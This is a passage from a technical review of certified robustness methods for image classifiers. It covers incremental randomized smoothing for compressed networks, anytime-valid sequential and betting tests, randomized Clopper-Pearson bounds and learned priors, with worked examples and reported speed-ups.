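Let f be the old base classifier and f′ the new one. For a given input x, define ζ as the probability that they return different classes on the same noisy copy:

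ζ = P(f(x + ε) ≠ f′(x + ε)), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

Suppose that f′ does not return the class c_A on some noisy copy. Then either f did not return c_A on that copy, or the two networks disagreed. The probability of one event or another is at most the sum of their probabilities, so

P(f′ ≠ c_A) ≤ P(f ≠ c_A) + P(f ≠ f′).

The left-hand side is 1 − p_A′, where p_A′ is the new network's probability of returning c_A. The right-hand side is (1 − p_A) + ζ. Rearranging gives

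p_A′ ≥ p_A − ζ.

Neither p_A nor ζ is known exactly. IRS takes the lower bound L on p_A from the old certification and computes an upper bound U on ζ from the paired votes. If L − U is above one half, the new smoothed classifier has the certified radius

σΦ⁻¹(L − U).

The bound is pessimistic because it counts every disagreement as a lost vote for c_A, even when the new network returns c_A and the old one did not, or when the two return different classes, neither of which is c_A. Counting only the copies on which f returned c_A and f′ did not would give a smaller U, and the same argument would still prove the certificate.

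### Why a small ζ takes fewer samples

A probability close to 0 or 1 takes fewer samples to estimate than one near 0.5. Ugare and colleagues calculate that reaching a certain precision with the Clopper-Pearson method takes 216,900 samples if the true probability is 0.5, but 41,500 if it is 0.05. The probability that a network and its quantized version disagree is usually below 0.05.

When m paired votes show no disagreement at all, the upper bound is

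U = 1 − α^(1/m),

which is about 6.9/m for α = 0.001. Ten times as many copies then reduce the error to a tenth, and not just to about a third as for an ordinary vote share.

For example, suppose 95.2% of 100,000 noisy copies voted for the old network's top class, so L = 0.95 and the old radius is 1.64σ. The user quantizes the network, runs it on 1,000 of the same noisy copies, and finds no disagreement. U is then 0.0069, and the new network's p_A is at least 0.943, which certifies a radius of 1.58σ.

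If the user instead ran CERTIFY from scratch on the new network with 1,000 fresh copies, the network would assign about 952 of them to the top class. At the same overall confidence, the lower bound would be 0.929 and the radius 1.47σ. Matching 1.58σ would take about 5,400 fresh copies.

The advantage disappears if the networks disagree more often. With eight disagreements among the 1,000 copies, U rises to 0.021, and both methods certify about the same radius.

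The same calculation for other inputs gives these radii, in multiples of σ. It assumes that the new network gets the same share of votes as the old one:

| Share of votes | Old network, 100,000 copies | New network, 1,000 fresh copies | IRS, 1,000 copies, no disagreement | IRS, 1,000 copies, five disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 1.26 | 1.13 | 1.23 | 1.18 |
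| 99% | 2.29 | 2.00 | 2.10 | 1.92 |

At 99%, five disagreements are enough to make IRS worse than fresh sampling. Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1, so subtracting even a small U removes much of the radius, while nearly unanimous fresh votes give a precise estimate. If the old network's 100,000 votes were unanimous, IRS certifies at most 2.46σ with 1,000 copies, while 1,000 unanimous fresh votes certify 2.50σ.

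### Sharing the error budget

IRS splits its error budget between two bounds, much as CertifyAdp splits its budget among its stages. The old lower bound L fails with probability at most α, and the new upper bound U fails with probability at most α_ζ. A false certificate therefore has probability at most α + α_ζ, even though both bounds are computed from the same noise.

Ugare and colleagues set both allowances to 0.001, for a total of 0.002, which is twice the usual failure probability. They give the fresh certifications in their comparison the same total, so the speed-ups do not come from a weaker guarantee. A user who wants 0.001 overall can allow 0.0005 for each bound and recompute L from the old votes. In the example above, this lowers the radius by less than 0.01σ.

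When a user certifies several versions, all the certificates for a given input depend on the same L. For ten networks fixed in advance, the chance that any of them gets a false certificate on that input is at most 0.001 + 10 × 0.001, or 1.1%. For ten fresh certifications at 0.002 each, the bound would be 2%. But if L is too high for some input, all ten IRS certificates for that input may be false.

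### The algorithm and its saved seeds

To certify the original network, IRS runs CERTIFY as usual and stores, for each input, the top class, the lower bound L, the class the network returned on every noisy copy, and the random seeds that generated the noise. A seed is the starting number of a random-number generator, and the same seed always produces the same noise. Seeds take up far less space than the noisy images would, and the extra memory stayed below 2 megabytes in the largest experiment.

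To certify the new network on the same input, IRS first checks whether L is below a threshold γ close to 1. If so, IRS regenerates the noise for some of the old copies, runs the new network on them, and compares each prediction with the stored one. It computes U from the number of disagreements. IRS then returns the old top class with radius σΦ⁻¹(L − U), or abstains if L − U is at most one half.

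If L is at least γ, IRS falls back on certifying the new network from scratch, using fresh noise and the whole error allowance of 0.002. Both branches run the new network the same number of times, so γ affects the radius but not the running time.

Ugare and colleagues tried several values of γ on a few validation images and chose 0.99 for CIFAR-10 and 0.995 for ImageNet. Varying γ between 0.9 and 0.999 changed the average certified radius (ACR) by no more than about 2%.

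The saved seeds halve the computation, because with fresh noise IRS would have to run both networks on every copy to find out whether they disagree. The seeds must recreate the noise exactly, but a random-number generator may give different results on a CPU and a GPU. A mismatch would make the networks appear to disagree much more often, so IRS would certify little or nothing. It would not produce false certificates, because the inequality p_A′ ≥ p_A − ζ also holds when the two networks see different noise.

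Using the saved noise to select a network is riskier, because the Clopper-Pearson bound assumes that the new network was fixed before anyone looked at its votes. A tuning tool that repeatedly adjusts the compression and tests it on the same noise will favour versions that agree with the original partly by luck. The user can avoid this by drawing new noise for the final version, which requires running both networks, or by fixing the list of candidates beforehand and dividing α_ζ among them.

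### Measured speed-ups

Ugare and colleagues tested 20-layer and 110-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using 500 images in each experiment. With equal numbers of noisy copies, IRS and CERTIFY take about the same time, but IRS usually certifies larger radii. They therefore calculate the speed-up from the time each method takes to reach the same average certified radius (ACR), excluding the time spent certifying the original network.

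In the main experiment, CERTIFY first certified the original networks at σ = 1.0 with 100,000 copies per image. IRS and CERTIFY then each certified the int8 versions with 5,000 to 50,000 copies. For the 110-layer network, IRS needed 0.71 hours to reach an ACR that took CERTIFY 2.91 hours, a 4.1-fold speed-up. IRS also reached ACRs above 0.565, which CERTIFY did not reach at any sample size tested.

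The saving on ImageNet was much smaller. An ACR of 0.875 took 22.45 hours instead of 27.82, and an ACR of 0.90 took 40.58 hours instead of 53.93, for speed-ups of 1.24 and 1.33. (These runs were slow because the software library did not yet support int8 networks on GPUs, so the int8 versions ran on a CPU.)

To cover more kinds of compression, Ugare and colleagues repeated the comparison with a tenth of the samples, using 10,000 copies for the original network and 100 to 1,000 for each compressed one. These are some of the average speed-ups, where float16 is a 16-bit number format:

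| Network | σ | float16 | int8 | 5% pruned | 10% pruned | 20% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20 layers | 0.25 | 1.37× | 1.30× | 1.30× | 1.25× | 0.99× |
| CIFAR-10, 20 layers | 1.0 | 2.85× | 2.65× | 2.50× | 2.09× | 1.39× |
| CIFAR-10, 110 layers | 0.25 | 1.42× | 1.29× | 1.35× | 1.24× | 1.04× |
| CIFAR-10, 110 layers | 0.5 | 1.97× | 1.77× | 1.83× | 1.60× | 1.23× |
| CIFAR-10, 110 layers | 1.0 | 3.02× | 2.60× | 2.70× | 2.25× | 1.63× |
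| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.5 | 1.20× | 1.19× | 1.19× | 1.04× | 0.87× |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1.0 | 1.43× | 1.43× | 1.36× | 1.15× | 0.87× |

Across all nine combinations of network and noise level, the mean speed-up was 1.9 for float16, 1.5 for 10% pruning and 1.1 for 20% pruning. The lowest speed-up for pruned networks is given as 0.99 in the paper's text, but its table contains two values of 0.87 on ImageNet.

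The speed-up grows with σ because heavier noise makes the votes less lopsided. IRS gives no speed-up on images with an L above γ, which for the 110-layer network were 36% of CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.25 and 3% at σ = 1.0. The higher noise level also lowers the original smoothed classifier's accuracy from 76.6% to 55.6%.

Compression changed the smoothed classifiers' accuracy by at most two percentage points, and some compressed versions scored slightly higher than the original.

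### When the networks disagree too often

With 1,000 paired copies, the average upper bound on ζ was between 0.006 and 0.01 for the quantized networks. The lowest of these bounds are about as small as 1,000 copies allow, so the real disagreement rate was probably lower. Pruning 20% of the weights raised the bound to between 0.02 and 0.04 on CIFAR-10 and between 0.07 and 0.09 on ImageNet. With U = 0.08, an input with L = 0.95 has a certified radius of only 1.13σ, whereas using 1,000 fresh copies would give 1.47σ.

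The pruned networks may not have been that much less robust. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, pruning 20% of the weights lowered the smoothed classifier's accuracy only from 63.8% to 63.0%, even though the average bound on ζ was 0.09. Many of the changed votes probably cancelled out or moved from one wrong class to another, but IRS counts them all against the new network.

More samples cannot remove this loss. As the number of copies grows, U approaches the true ζ, and IRS still subtracts it. Fresh sampling has no such limit, so it eventually overtakes IRS. For the 20-layer network, the speed-ups changed as follows when Ugare and colleagues used more samples for both the original and the compressed versions (bfloat16 is another 16-bit format, with fewer significant digits than float16):

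| Copies for the original network | int8, σ = 0.25 | bfloat16, σ = 0.25 | int8, σ = 1.0 | bfloat16, σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.30× | 1.29× | 2.65× | 2.41× |
| 100,000 | 1.27× | 1.11× | 4.31× | 2.40× |
| 1,000,000 | 1.15× | 0.93× | 5.85× | 1.25× |

The highest value, 5.85, is well above the 4.1 in the abstract, but it required a million copies of each image for the original network. The bfloat16 version, which probably disagreed with the original more often, lost most of its advantage with that many copies.

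Another experiment with the 20-layer network at σ = 1.0 varied the sample size for the new network alone. IRS was faster when the new network used at most 70% as many copies as the original. At 75% and 80%, CERTIFY reached ACRs that IRS could not. IRS is therefore useful for someone who accepts a somewhat smaller radius than certifying from scratch would give.

### The first certification has to exist

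IRS still needs the original network's full set of samples, and Lin and colleagues list it among the methods that still depend on extensive sampling. Suppose certifying the original network takes 100,000 samples per input, and IRS needs 12,500 samples to match what CERTIFY achieves with 50,000 on each compressed version. If the user needs certificates only for the compressed versions, IRS saves computation overall once there are at least three of them. If the speed-up were 1.75 instead of fourfold, it would take at least five.

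The old certificates also have to cover the same inputs at the same noise level. Developers who recertify a fixed test set meet this condition, but a deployed system that receives new images does not, because the old network has no stored votes for them. Reusing information between different inputs is a separate problem, which researchers have studied since 2024. If the original network abstained on an input, IRS abstains too, even if the new network could easily be certified on it.

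CertifyAdp needs no earlier certificate and saves far more than IRS at a small target radius. Ugare and colleagues compare IRS only with CERTIFY, so their results do not show how much IRS would add for a user who only needs to know whether each input passes at a fixed radius.

Another option is to make each forward pass faster. *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks* (Lin, Lou and colleagues, 2021) had already introduced IntRS, a form of smoothing for devices that can only calculate with integers. IntRS replaces Gaussian noise with a discrete version restricted to evenly spaced values, and the paper proves a matching ℓ2 radius. The method certifies the quantized network from scratch and needs as many noisy copies of each input as standard smoothing, but it ran four to five times as fast as the floating-point method on ordinary CPUs and mobile devices.

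### Reusing other kinds of proof

IRS adapts an idea from deterministic verification, which proves robustness by analysing a network's calculations instead of sampling. The same research group's *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) presents IVAN, a tool that reuses the structure of a network's old proof to verify an updated version of the network. Its theory covers changes to the last layer, as in some kinds of fine-tuning. Ugare and colleagues say that such deterministic methods cannot scale to ImageNet.

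Reuse can also waste time there. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studies templates, which are stored ranges of values at an intermediate layer for which the verifier has already proved the answer. If a new query's values fall inside a template, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. On networks where few queries matched, templates slowed verification by 10.1% on average. The paper's tool, FastCert, first tries 200 queries per image and turns templates off if they seem useless, which reduced the average slowdown to 1.6%.

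A similar check would suit IRS. A user could measure the disagreement rate on a few spare images and certify from scratch if the rate is high. This would probably have avoided the slowdowns on the heavily pruned ImageNet networks. It would not affect soundness, because the spare images are not used in the certificates.

Training might also reduce the disagreement. Xu and Singh's method, CACTUS, trains a network and its compressed versions together so that all remain accurate and certifiable. They tested it with deterministic certificates, not randomized smoothing, so its effect on ζ is unknown.

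### Fine-tuned models and repeated updates

The inequality behind IRS holds for any two networks, including a model before and after fine-tuning, but the experiments cover only quantization and pruning. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) measured disagreement for a wider range of updates, but for a different problem, certifying that an updated model is no less accurate than the old one. The approach is similar. When two models give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so their accuracies cannot differ by more than their disagreement rate. If that rate is below the tolerated loss of accuracy, the user can approve the update without labelling any data.

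The median disagreement was close to zero for int8 quantization and for retraining with a new random seed. Compressing the classifier by halving the rank of its final weight matrix produced a median disagreement of 15% and lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points. Disagreement reached 31% for language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters that were fine-tuned by training small added matrices.

Balachandran measured these rates over ordinary inputs, and the rate on noisy copies of a single image could be higher or lower. But if ζ were 0.31, IRS could certify a radius of at most 0.5σ, even where the old network's votes were unanimous. The user would then do better to certify the fine-tuned model from scratch.

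Balachandran also addresses models that developers update repeatedly. Making the error allowance for the k-th update proportional to 1/k² keeps the total chance of error bounded for any number of updates, because the sum of 1/k² is finite. If IRS used this rule with a total α_ζ of 0.001, the allowance would be 0.0006 for the first update and 0.000006 for the tenth. Assuming no disagreements, the tenth update would need about 74% more paired copies than a single update with the full allowance to get the same U. IRS would also have to compare each version with the original network, whose votes it has stored, and the user would have to run the full certification again once a version differed too much from the original.

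## 2024 to 2026: sequential tests that are valid at every stopping time

Recertification only helps when an earlier network has processed the same inputs. For a new input, CertifyAdp can decide quickly whether it passes at a target radius, but its stages are far apart, so an input that needs 150 votes is not decided until the batch of 1,000, and one that needs 15,000 is not decided until the batch of 120,000. In 2024, Voráček presented tests that let the user check the votes after every noisy copy, for as long as they like, while keeping the chance of a false certificate at or below α. On CIFAR-10, the best of these tests decided the same radii with 15% to 73% fewer noisy copies than CertifyAdp.

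### The fewest votes a test can need

Voráček defines a task in which a procedure compares the unknown p_A with a known threshold, Φ(r/σ). After each vote, the procedure declares p_A above the threshold, declares it below, or draws another vote. Its probability of error must be at most α, and it should use as few votes as possible.

CERTIFY instead fixes α and the sample size, so it does not control the chance of missing a valid certificate. Voráček points out that on most inputs this chance is needlessly small. For example, 1,000 votes reduce the chance of a wrong decision to about two in a billion when the true probability is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4, but CERTIFY would draw another 99,000.

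The benchmark for such a task is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It requires knowing p_A in advance, so it cannot be used in practice. After each vote, the test computes the ratio of the probability of the votes so far under the true p_A to their probability if p_A were equal to the threshold p. A vote for the top class multiplies this ratio by p_A/p, and any other vote multiplies it by (1 − p_A)/(1 − p). The test stops when the ratio reaches 1/α.

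The logarithm of the ratio therefore rises, on average, by this amount per vote:

D(p_A‖p) = p_A ln(p_A/p) + (1 − p_A) ln((1 − p_A)/(1 − p)).

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily data can tell two probabilities apart. The logarithm has to rise by ln(1/α) in total, so the expected number of votes is about

ln(1/α) / D(p_A‖p).

If r = σ and α = 0.001, the threshold is 0.841 and ln(1/α) is 6.9. For an input with p_A = 0.95, the divergence is 0.058 and the ideal test needs about 120 votes. For p_A = 0.86, the divergence is 0.00135 and the test needs about 5,100. When p_A is near the threshold, halving the distance between them roughly quadruples the number of votes.

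### Dividing the error budget among unlimited looks

Voráček gives two usable methods. Both produce a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one after each vote. With probability at least 1 − α, all of the intervals contain p_A, so the user can stop at any moment, for any reason, and use the latest one.

CertifyAdp splits α equally among its four stages. An equal split is impossible with an unlimited number of looks, but unequal shares work as long as they add up to α.

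One simple method is to compute a lower bound after every vote t with an error allowance such as α/(t(t + 1)). These allowances add up to α, but they shrink so quickly that after 65,536 votes the bound would be about 2.3 times as far below the observed share as CERTIFY's bound for the same votes.

Voráček's first method looks only when the number of votes has doubled: after 2, 4, 8, 16 votes and so on. The k-th look gets an allowance of

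α_k = α/(k(k + 1)).

Because 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), neighbouring terms cancel and the allowances again add up to α. Between looks, the method keeps the previous interval, which remains valid. The interval after 65,536 votes is now only the sixteenth, so its allowance is α/272. Its lower bound is 1.45 times as far from the observed share as CERTIFY's.

The width of these intervals after t votes is of the order of

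√((ln(1/α) + ln ln t)/t).

The term ln ln t is needed because the votes may be checked any number of times. It grows slowly, from 2.4 at 100,000 votes to 3.1 at ten billion, but no confidence sequence can avoid it. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the observed share of votes keeps straying from the true probability p_A by amounts of the order of √(ln ln t/t), however long the sampling goes on. Intervals that shrank faster would eventually miss p_A, so Voráček's first method has the best possible width up to a constant factor.

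Doubling is convenient for the proof but a little wasteful, since an input that could be decided after 1,100 votes isn't decided until 2,048. In the experiments, Voráček looks each time the sample has grown by 10% and uses allowances of 5α/((k + 4)(k + 5)), which shrink more slowly at the start. Looking more often wastes fewer votes but makes the test at each look stricter. The exact settings have little effect on the results.

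### Betting against the threshold

The second method starts from a betting game. Suppose a gambler wants to show that p_A does not equal some value p. Before each vote, the gambler divides all their money between "top class" and "any other class". Money on the top class pays 1/p times the stake if that class gets the vote, and money on "any other class" pays 1/(1 − p) times the stake if another class does.

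If p_A really is p, these odds are fair. Let q̂ be the fraction placed on the top class. The gambler's wealth is then multiplied, on average, by

p · (q̂/p) + (1 − p) · ((1 − q̂)/(1 − p)) = q̂ + (1 − q̂) = 1.

No strategy makes money on average. By Ville's inequality, if wealth starts at 1, never becomes negative and does not grow on average, the probability that it *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. So if the gambler's wealth reaches 1,000, the user can reject p at α = 0.001, however many times they have checked.

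A gambler who knew p_A would do best to bet exactly the fraction p_A on the top class, which reproduces Wald's test. Since p_A is unknown, the gambler has to estimate it from earlier votes. The plain observed share doesn't work, because after one vote it is 0 or 1, and betting everything on one outcome leads to bankruptcy as soon as the other occurs. Voráček uses the Krichevsky-Trofimov estimate instead. After H votes for the top class out of t, the next bet is

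q̂ = (H + ½)/(t + 1),

as though half a vote for each side had come in before the sampling began.

Suppose the threshold is 0.841 and every vote goes to the top class. The first bet is 0.5, so the first vote reduces the wealth to 0.5/0.841 = 0.59. The second bet is 0.75, and the wealth falls to 0.53. The fourth bet, 0.875, is the first above the threshold, and each vote from then on increases the wealth. The wealth passes 1,000 at vote 55. One dissenting vote delays this to vote 76, and two delay it to vote 91.

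A single test planned in advance would need only 40 unanimous votes, so checking after every vote increases the number of votes needed. At larger samples, it also reduces the number of dissenting votes allowed. CertifyAdp's first stage certifies an input with four dissenting votes out of 100, while the betting test has stopped by then only if there were at most two.

To form a confidence sequence, the gambler must play a separate game against every possible value of p. The bets depend only on the votes, so they are the same in every game, and the logarithm of the wealth is a convex function of p. The values not yet rejected therefore form an interval, and a binary search finds its two ends. A decision at one radius requires only the game against the threshold. If the threshold has been rejected and lies below the interval, every smaller value has been rejected too. A false certificate would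 require the gambler to have also won the game against the true p_A, which happens with probability at most α.

The wealth depends on how many votes each side received, but not on their order. For a given threshold and α, the user can therefore calculate beforehand how many votes the top class needs at each sample size, such as the 55, 76 and 91 above. Filling in this table up to N votes takes at most 2N short steps. The same table works for every image, and the test only has to compare the top class's vote count with the table entry.

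Voráček proves that the betting intervals have a width of order √((ln(1/α) + ln t)/t). For large t, this is worse than the width from the union-bound method, because ln t grows faster than ln ln t. At the sample sizes that matter here, the two widths are close, and the betting intervals are often narrower.

These are approximate average numbers of votes for a decision at r = σ with α = 0.001, leaving out the copies used to guess the top class:

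| p_A | Wald's ideal | Betting | CertifyAdp, four stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50 | 70 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 120 | 160 | 660 |
| 0.90 | 480 | 680 | 1,300 |
| 0.86 | 5,100 | 8,300 | 16,000 |
| 0.85 | 24,000 | 42,000 | 115,000 |
| 0.55 | 30 | 40 | 100 |

How much betting saves over CertifyAdp depends on where an input lies relative to the fixed stages. At p_A = 0.99, the first batch of 100 samples is nearly always enough, so betting saves little. At 0.95, the first batch fails more than half the time, and CertifyAdp must draw 1,000 more.

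When tests are this short, guessing the top class takes a large share of the samples. CERTIFY uses a first batch of 100 copies for this guess, which is more than the whole test needs for the easiest inputs. A much smaller batch would be just as sound.

An input whose p_A equals the threshold will usually keep the betting test running forever. Even at p_A = 0.845, the test takes about 255,000 votes on average, more than twice CERTIFY's budget. The user therefore needs a limit on the number of votes, especially if an attacker can submit inputs near the threshold to waste computation. Abstaining at the limit is always sound. Unlike with CertifyAdp, the user can return to an undecided input later and continue from the votes already counted, because the error budget covers any number of further looks.

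### One sequence for every radius

CertifyAdp needs a separate run for each target radius, whereas a confidence sequence needs only one run because its lower bound L holds at all times and doesn't depend on the target radius. The user can compute σΦ⁻¹(L) after any vote, follow it as it grows, and test any number of target radii against the same votes. The total chance of a false certificate remains α, even if the user searches for the largest radius that passes.

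If the user keeps sampling to 100,000 votes, betting certifies a slightly smaller radius than CERTIFY. The radius is 1.25σ instead of 1.26σ when the top class gets 90% of the votes, and 3.65σ instead of 3.81σ when the votes are unanimous.

The same property gives a firmer basis to the idea behind Input-Specific Sampling (ISS), in which Chen and colleagues use a pilot batch to choose a sample size for each input. With a confidence sequence, the user can sample until the interval is short enough. The upper end of the interval then limits how much further sampling could increase the radius, and this limit holds with probability 1 − α instead of only in a typical run.

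Voráček tested this on 500 CIFAR-10 images by sampling until the two-sided interval for p_A was narrower than a given width, at 99.9% confidence. These are the average numbers of noisy copies:

| Width | Union bound | Betting | Staged method of Horváth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 21,513 | 20,918 | 81,080 |
| 0.02 | 49,198 | 47,215 | 94,900 |
| 0.01 | 197,628 | 199,771 | 768,560 |

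Betting is slightly better at the two larger widths and slightly worse at the smallest, as the width formulas suggest. The staged method's count hardly changes between 0.03 and 0.02 and then jumps eightfold, as expected if the method has to draw a much larger batch whenever its interval narrowly misses the required width.

At a width of 0.01, these runs take about twice as many copies as CERTIFY. A fixed width in p_A gives a wider range of radii when p_A is near 1, because Φ⁻¹ is much steeper there, so a user who cares about the radius should apply the stopping rule to the radius itself. Such a rule would never stop on an input with unanimous votes, because the upper end of the interval for p_A stays at 1, where the radius is infinite. It would need a maximum budget, like the one ISS uses as its reference point.

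### Randomized Clopper-Pearson bounds

Voráček also improves the bound for a sample size fixed in advance. The Clopper-Pearson bound is conservative because n votes can produce only n + 1 different bounds. For most values of p_A, the bound exceeds p_A with probability less than α. The gap between this probability and α is greatest when p_A is near 1. If p_A exceeds α^(1/n), the bound can never be too high, because even a unanimous vote gives a bound of only α^(1/n).

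The remedy, which goes back to work by W. L. Stevens in 1950, is to add a random number W, drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The ordinary lower bound is the p at which k or more votes would occur with probability α. The randomized bound counts the outcome "exactly k votes" only with weight W:

P(more than k votes) + W · P(exactly k votes) = α.

Since W is at most 1, the new bound is never below the old one. Voráček proves that the new bound exceeds p_A with probability exactly α, whatever the value of p_A, and that no other valid bound is better at ruling out probabilities that are too low.

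For a unanimous vote, the equation gives L = (α/W)^(1/n). With 100 votes, the usual bound always certifies a radius of 1.50σ. The randomized bound certifies at least 1.55σ in half of runs, at least 1.70σ in a tenth and at least 2.00σ in a hundredth. With 100,000 votes, a tenth of runs gain 0.1σ or more over the usual 3.81σ, and half gain less than 0.03σ. The randomized bound turns the sharp drop at the end of the certified-accuracy curve into a gradual decline, but barely changes the rest of the curve.

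The extra radius comes from the random draw of W, not from better evidence about the network. If W is 0.001 or less, a unanimous vote produces a bound of 1 and an infinite radius, which is almost certainly false. The guarantee still holds because this happens in at most one run in a thousand. But a user who redraws W until the radius looks good loses the guarantee. Even two honest users with identical votes can publish different radii.

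A larger gain comes from bounding the runner-up's probability separately. In Voráček's experiment on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, this raised the average certified radius from 0.50 to 0.61. He also shows that α has to cover only two bounds, however many classes there are. The user needs an upper bound only for whichever class is currently second in the vote. If that class is not the true runner-up, it has at least as many votes as the true runner-up, so its bound is at least as high. The certificate can therefore fail only if the bound for the top class or the bound for the true runner-up fails.

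### Savings on CIFAR-10

The main comparison used a 40-layer wide residual network at σ = 1, trained with noise. Voráček ran CertifyAdp with the four stages that Horváth and colleagues recommend, then trained the same architecture again and repeated the experiment. The table shows the average number of noisy copies per image:

| Network | Target radius | CertifyAdp | Union bound | Betting | Betting's saving |
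|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 1,976 | 635 | 531 | 3.7× |
| First | 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 | 1.7× |
| First | 2.0 | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 | 2.2× |
| Retrained | 0.5 | 4,150 | 2,665 | 2,206 | 1.9× |
| Retrained | 1.25 | 2,266 | 1,674 | 1,665 | 1.4× |
| Retrained | 2.0 | 4,760 | 3,717 | 3,932 | 1.2× |

The betting test uses 25 to 188 times fewer copies than CERTIFY's 100,000. CertifyAdp already achieved most of that reduction, using 21 to 51 times fewer copies than CERTIFY on the same networks.

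The two networks differ only in their training run, yet betting needs four times as many copies for one as for the other at radius 0.5. A few images close to the threshold probably account for most of the sampling, as in Horváth and colleagues' experiments, and a new training run changes which images those are. The 3.7-fold saving is the best of six results and should not be taken as typical.

CertifyAdp could also have done somewhat better by keeping the votes from earlier stages or using the five-stage schedule that Horváth and colleagues tested.

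Voráček repeated the comparison for perturbations measured by the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values, which calls for uniform instead of Gaussian noise. Betting reduced the average from 423 copies to 138 at radius 0.5, but only from 3,520 to 2,680 at radius 1. The tests work unchanged with uniform noise because they use only yes-or-no votes and do not depend on how the noise is distributed.

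The saving in time is smaller than the saving in copies. For the first network in the table, CertifyAdp took 0.13, 0.23 and 0.30 seconds per image at the three radii, and betting took 0.05, 0.17 and 0.17, so betting was 2.6, 1.4 and 1.8 times as fast. In one of the ℓ1 experiments, betting used 15% fewer copies than CertifyAdp but took 0.31 seconds against 0.30.

By these figures, CertifyAdp processed about 15,000 copies per second, and betting processed between 11,000 and 13,000. Batching is a plausible reason for the difference. A GPU is efficient only when it processes many copies at once, and Voráček used batches of 100. CertifyAdp's stages are multiples of 100, so each batch can hold copies of a single image. A test that may stop after 55 votes is less suited to batches of 100. Voráček filled each batch with copies of several undecided images, starting with those that had the fewest votes,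 which requires more bookkeeping. Nobody has measured how much of the difference this explains, and the times for the quickest tests are rounded too coarsely to calculate it.

Mixing images in a batch also requires many images to be waiting. A camera that has to certify one frame at a time would fill the batch with copies of that frame, so an input that needs 55 votes would use 100. The extra votes don't weaken the guarantee, but the wealth may pass 1,000 at vote 55 and fall below it by vote 100. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which applies the same kind of test to the reliability of AI agents, points out that the certificate is still valid in such a case. Ville's inequality limits the chance that the wealth *ever* reaches 1,000, so later votes cannot revoke the result. Software that checks only the current wealth would lose valid certificates.

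### A learned prior for each image

The Krichevsky-Trofimov estimate starts every image with a bet of one half, although most images have a p_A near 1, so the first few bets lose money. *Halt Fast! Early Stopping for Certified Robustness* (Cullen, Montague and Rubinstein, 2026) trains a small network to predict a better starting point for each image. The network predicts a prior, a probability distribution that describes which values of p_A are plausible before any vote comes in.

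The prior steers an e-process, which is a running measure of the evidence against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most 1 whenever the user stops. The gambler's wealth in Voráček's test is a simple example. Choe and Ramdas (2024), in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, explain that e-processes are more than a convenient choice, since every admissible test that allows stopping at any time must rest on one. (An admissible test is one that no other test improves on across the board.)

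A simple way to turn a prior into bets is to treat it as a number of imaginary votes. The Krichevsky-Trofimov estimate uses half a vote for each side. Suppose the small network instead predicts 19 votes for the top class and one against, which makes the first bet 0.95. If the threshold is 0.841 and p_A is 0.95, the average number of real votes needed falls from about 160 to about 130, compared with Wald's ideal of 120.

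A bad prediction makes the test take longer. If the prior is worth ten votes for each side, the gambler starts out firmly believing that p_A is near one half. The test then needs almost 400 votes for the same image, because the real votes have to outweigh the prior's imaginary ones while the gambler's wealth keeps falling.

The certificate is just as reliable in either case. The calculation that showed the odds to be fair holds for any bet q̂ that the gambler places before seeing the vote. If p_A is below the threshold, no prior can make the wealth grow on average, and Ville's inequality still limits the chance of a false certificate to α, even if an attacker designs the image to mislead the small network. This limit would no longer be guaranteed if the network used some of the votes to set the prior and the test then counted those votes again.

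*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* simulated 8,000 streams of 500 yes-or-no results each, with the success rate exactly at the threshold of 0.8, where a false certificate is most likely. With α at 5%, at most 4.71% of the streams ever received a false certificate for any of the six bet sizes tested.

The harm from a bad prior is also easy to limit. Choe and Ramdas note that the average of e-processes computed from the same data is also an e-process. A user could therefore split the starting money equally between a gambler with the learned prior and one with the Krichevsky-Trofimov estimate. Their combined wealth is always at least half of what the better gambler would have had with all the starting money. For the image with p_A = 0.95, making up for the lost half takes about 12 extra votes, so even the bad prior above would raise the average only from 160 votes to about 172.

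Cullen and colleagues report using 20 times fewer samples than "traditional methods", with similar certification performance. If the baseline is CERTIFY with 100,000 copies, their method needs about 5,000 per image. It is unclear how much of this saving comes from the learned prior. In a yes-or-no decision at one radius, no prior can beat Wald's ideal, so a learned prior can save at most about a quarter of the votes used by Voráček's betting test at p_A = 0.95, and about two fifths at 0.86. The rest of the saving must come from stopping early, which needs no learning. Running the same e-process with a standard prior for every image would separate the two effects.

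The 20-fold figure is also smaller than the savings Voráček reports over a fixed budget, but his tests decide only a single radius. A method that tries to match CERTIFY's certified radii has to keep sampling after the answer at a modest radius is clear.

Cullen and colleagues also use the freedom to stop at any time for what they call resource triage, in which the computation spent on an input depends on how much risk the application can accept for that input. A driving system, for instance, could allow a false-certificate rate of one in a million for images with pedestrians and one in a thousand for the rest. The ideal test at p_A = 0.95 would then take 240 votes for the first group and 120 for the second. The system must choose the rate based on the application's needs, not the votes, but it does not have to plan a sample size for either group. One average they report from their triage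 experiment on the CIFAR-10 test set is about 1,450 noisy copies per image.

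## 2024 to 2026: predicting the noisy votes instead of sampling them

The sequential tests still run the network on noisy copies of every input, and even Cullen and colleagues use their learned prior only to place the first bets. Other researchers try to predict the outcome of the vote and skip most or all of the sampling. Accelerated Smoothing (2024) and RRISE (2026) train a second network on votes counted for other images. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing (2026) estimates the outcome from the network's behaviour near the clean image. All three are fast, but none keeps CERTIFY's pointwise guarantee, because a prediction can be wrong in ways that a confidence bound for random votes does not cover.

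### Sharing noise between inputs

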